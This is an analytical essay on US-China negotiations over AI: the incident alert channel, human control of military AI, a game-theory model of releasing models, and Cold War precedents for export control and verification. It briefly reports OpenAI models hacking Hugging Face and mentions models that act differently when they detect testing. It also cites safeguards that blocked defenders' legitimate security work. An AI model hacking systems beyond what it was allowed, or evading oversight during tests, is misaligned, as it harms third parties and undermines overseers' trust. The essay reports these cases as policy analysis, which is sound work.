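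That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks again, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Both governments published the results of Xi's state visit on 26 September. The table compares the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

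| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

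The texts are so similar that negotiators probably settled them together. Oddly, the White House says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, but a government that wanted to avoid disclosing an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was too ordinary to count as super intelligence.

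China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). In its account of the dialogue, the White House promised only an exchange of views.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in command of them, and he warned against illusions about the countries' differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out that the talks carry no commitment to slow development.

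The alert channel might be used for incidents like one last summer, when OpenAI's models hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). If an American model did the same to Alibaba, engineers in Hangzhou would see an intrusion from American addresses and might reasonably suspect the National Security Agency. A prompt warning from Washington that the intrusion was an accident could stop Beijing from retaliating.

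But the warning would also reveal that an American laboratory had lost control of a model, and roughly what the model could do. The Chinese government might not believe it, since a spy agency caught breaking in would have good reason to blame a runaway model. The channel therefore needs people on each side who can exchange technical evidence quickly.

When the United States and China announced the channel, nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Two days before the next summit, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

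### Shenzhen and Miami

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said the rule covered "any military decisions", and later only "major" operations. A drone's choice between two trucks is a military decision but not a major operation, so the narrower rule would not cover most battlefield uses. Even the narrower rule goes further than the Lima understanding, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

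The other reported result is much less substantial. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the guardrails don't oblige either country to do anything. Trump also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

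Neither understanding affects who may use a model. For example, a Chinese company can promise that a person will approve every missile launch and still publish the weights of a model that can be used to hack banks.

Trump and Xi's next chance to reach an agreement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December, RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "supporting super intelligence" among the summit's themes, but tariffs appear to be the main unresolved issue between the United States and China, so an agreement there on access to models would be surprising.

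### Allies and the United Nations

America's allies cooperate much more closely on testing than on access. Government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network in November 2024, without China, and have run joint exercises to see whether different countries' laboratories get the same results from the same model. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The Five Eyes countries have issued joint warnings about AI-assisted attacks. Under the G7's voluntary code of conduct, agreed in 2023, developers should assess and reduce risks before they release a model.

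None of these arrangements gives a member's companies a right to use frontier models. Britain's early role in testing Mythos Preview, for example, did not give most British banks access to the model. Emmanuel Macron's G7 proposal for trusted partners abroad addressed access, but it has not produced a guarantee.

The UN process is broader and weaker. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Both deal with non-military AI, and neither can bind a government. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

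On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI. Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that set up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

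States without frontier models worried that the proposals would restrict their access to the technology. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the French head of Hugging Face, told the council that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. An agreement that stopped the publication of such models would have left his team with worse tools.

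China offers these states an alternative. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy. Roytburg describes the organization's pitch as sharing AI so that a few American companies do not dominate. That pitch gives Beijing a reason to be careful about limits on open-weight models, which are the most useful thing it has to share.

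### Why two states release what both would rather withhold

Suppose two states have each built an equally dangerous model, and each must decide whether to withhold or release it without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are invented for illustration, with State A's listed first.

| | State B withholds | State B releases |
|---|---|---|
| State A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

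If State A expects B to withhold, A scores 3 by withholding too and 4 by releasing, because it wins the customers and influence that B gives up. If A expects B to release, it scores 0 by withholding and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases. B reasons the same way, so both release and score 1, when both could have scored 3 by withholding. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to withhold doesn't solve it, since each state still gains by breaking the promise.

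Now suppose criminals use a released model to attack hospitals and banks in the state that released it, cutting that state's score for releasing alone from 4 to 2. A state that expects the other to withhold now does better by withholding too, 3 against 2, but one that expects the other to release still does better by releasing, 1 against 0. Mutual withholding and mutual release can therefore both last, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

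Suppose A thinks B will withhold with probability *p*. Withholding is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Withholding is the better choice if *p* is more than one half.

In the original game, an agreement needs penalties because both sides want to cheat. If misuse also harms the state that released the model, each side mainly needs reassurance that the other will comply, which shared testing and honest warnings about accidents could help provide. If misuse became so bad that mutual release scored less than 0, each state would withhold regardless of what the other did, and they would hardly need an agreement.

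Which version is closer to reality depends largely on the danger. The rebound is strongest for biology, because a pandemic started with a model's help would cross borders. Cyberattacks also rebound, but there is no rebound when a model simply helps a country's engineers and scientists. The two governments therefore have the most to gain from a deal on pathogens and the least from one meant to preserve America's lead, which China has no reason to sign.

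New models arrive every few months, so the states also play the game repeatedly. Suppose, in the original game, that each state withholds until the other releases, then releases in every later round. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every round. If a state values each round at *d* times the one before, keeping the deal is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The state does at least as well by keeping the deal if *d* is at least a third. If the other side takes an extra round to notice, the cheating state gets 4 twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.58. Quick detection can therefore make up for some impatience. But a state that expects a single model to settle the contest expects no later rounds, so the prospect of retaliation won't deter it.

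The game's least realistic assumption is that both states have the model at the same time. American companies have usually developed such models first, so China cannot yet release what the United States is withholding. A more useful bargain might be for the follower to delay its release. If Z.AI had kept GLM-5.3's weights private for another 90 days, defenders would have gained up to 90 days to prepare against criminals, but no extra time against Chinese agencies that could use the model immediately. Beijing would want something in return. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so Washington might have to relax some of them to get the delay.

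### COCOM, Wassenaar and the non-proliferation treaty

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in 1950, had no treaty, and kept lists of goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries. Any member could veto another's request for an exception.

COCOM had some success because its members made most of the world's advanced equipment and feared the same enemy, but controlled goods still got through. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian firm supplied the controllers. COCOM could not impose penalties itself, so the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from America for three years.

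COCOM is a reasonable template for controlling chips, which depend on equipment and factories in the United States, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. It is a poor template for finished models because, although an alliance can keep its closed models from China, it cannot stop the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI from publishing theirs.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on lists of controlled items by consensus and exchange information about sales, but each makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's exports. Because additions need Russia's consent, the lists have been hard to update since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Groups of members have instead adopted matching controls outside the arrangement on items such as quantum computers.

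Wassenaar's members have also tried to control hacking tools, and the attempt went badly. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the control list, mainly to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers objected that the wording would also require them to get licences before sharing details of a flaw with colleagues abroad. Members added exemptions in 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the United States did not put its version into effect until 2022. Negotiators who try to define a "dangerous cyber model" will face the same difficulty, and any such model will lose its lead over competitors in far less than the four years this redrafting took.

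The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 goes furthest because it includes rivals and checks compliance. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

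Inspectors can check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because a bomb requires kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a few kinds of plant can make. Model weights are far easier to hide, so chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Even with uranium, inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly visited sites Iraq had declared.

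### Designing a limit that others can check

Negotiators must first decide what to limit, and that choice settles most of the rest.

| Limit | How another state could check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of a model above a tested level of ability | Watch download sites and test what appears there | Private use, secret transfers and theft |
| Selling access to certain users | Try to buy access; inspect the provider's records | Resellers and the state's own agencies |
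| Training runs above a certain size | Count chips, measure power use and inspect data centres | Smuggled chips and more efficient training methods |
| Military use without a human decision | Hardly any outside check exists | Nearly everything |

Publication is by far the easiest to check, since a company can't secretly offer a model to the whole world. It also matters most for keeping a model from criminals. The parties would still have to agree on the test. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the first talks to attempt something as basic as defining a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

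Training is much harder to check. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might do it. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory, from which nobody could reconstruct the weights. The developer would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, match them to the records, and repeat parts of the training to confirm the records were accurate. A fingerprint that matched no record would point to an undeclared run.

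Inspectors could check a fairly small sample of chips. If a country used 1 per cent of its registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But they can sample only chips they know about, and a secret run could use smuggled ones. China and the United States would also each have to let foreign inspectors rely on software inside their data centres.

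**Members.** A deal between the two producer states would cover nearly all frontier models and require only two governments to agree, but other countries would have no say in the limits imposed on them. A trade modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could give states that accept the limits assured access to models for peaceful work. The bank in Lyon could then use the best permitted model to check its software, and France would help police resellers in return. With AI, however, the same model can be both the peaceful tool and the weapon. India rejected the nuclear treaty as a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and a two-country AI deal would invite the same complaint.

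Agreements to limit the publication of model weights need more planning for breach than they usually get, because a fine or public rebuke comes too late once the weights are public. The state that fears publication should reward restraint in stages, for example by approving chip licences one quarter at a time and stopping if the other side publishes early. Each stage should be small, because China would keep any chips already delivered.

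The parties also need a way to withdraw. A member can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. Closed AI models lead open-weight ones in general ability by only about three months, so an AI agreement with the same notice period could end before the other side had adjusted. A shorter agreement that both sides renew often may better reflect what either can promise.

### Proposals from companies and researchers

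On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Asking for the tools first is sensible, because governments can't agree to a limit they have no means of applying. But having the tools doesn't give a state a reason to use them. In the original game above, even if both states had excellent tools for pacing, each would still prefer that only the other used them.

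Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants an American law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and lets the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford the requirements and small ones can't. The harder problem for foreign policy is that if the waiting period delayed each new American model by 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, a single round could use up the American lead in general ability. The lead might shrink by less, because a laboratory can do other research while it waits. Still, Amodei's plan for the United States depends heavily on the international verification he asked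 the Security Council for.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring the gap by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5, so a lower score means better prediction.

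Perplexity is attractive for an international agreement because it is a single number, and an inspector with access to the model could measure it on a secret text without asking the model to attack anything. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), objects that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He expects a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A developer could then make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of text. Kaplan works for a competitor, but he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on the idea.

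*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, focuses on checking compliance. It describes six largely independent methods for overseeing work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including programmes that protect whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat without being caught.

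The paper concedes that much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat it. The methods that depend on people are available now, but they would work better in some countries than in others. An American engineer who reports a secret training run can expect attention from newspapers and lawyers, while a Chinese engineer would risk prison under state-secrets law.

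These proposals mostly deal with how fast companies build models or how outsiders could check. None would settle whether the bank in Lyon may use the next Mythos.

### Is any deal with China worth having?

Sceptics can point to the agreement of September 2015, in which Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement had no means of verification, so the dispute came down to American accusations and Chinese denials, much as the dispute over distillation has in 2026.

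Hotlines have a poor record too. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way when it is most needed, because a government that feels wronged may at first care more about showing its anger than about getting information.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He told a Brookings event in October that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He would start with standards, principles and guidelines. Bessent, who runs the American side of the talks, says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories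 to keep their lead.

An equal limit could also constrain the United States more than China. Employees at American laboratories tend to talk, and journalists, courts and Congress can all expose a breach. A Chinese company that secretly trained a model for the state would face less of this scrutiny. The United States would also give up more because it is ahead, so a cap on the best models would hold back its developers before Chinese ones.

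Beijing has its own reasons for distrust, including the June order and the timing of the November chip rule. Chinese specialists are not asking for a grand bargain either. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps, including joint exercises and a shared vocabulary of risk. She worries that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

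American supporters of talks also ask for little. At the Brookings event, Kyle Chan suggested that each side begin by sharing selected information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed exchanges on how to build secure test environments and how to examine models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Sharing these methods would make both countries' models safer and reveal little about how to build more capable ones. Details of which attacks a model can carry out would be much more sensitive, and neither government should be expected to share them.

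The sceptics are right about limits on training and on secret military use, because a state could break them for years without being noticed. Their case is weaker against an agreed delay in publishing weights, because anyone could see a breach the day it happened. Such a delay would not stop Chinese intelligence from using the model, and a breach would still give criminals permanent access to the weights. But the US government could stop approving chip exports the same week.
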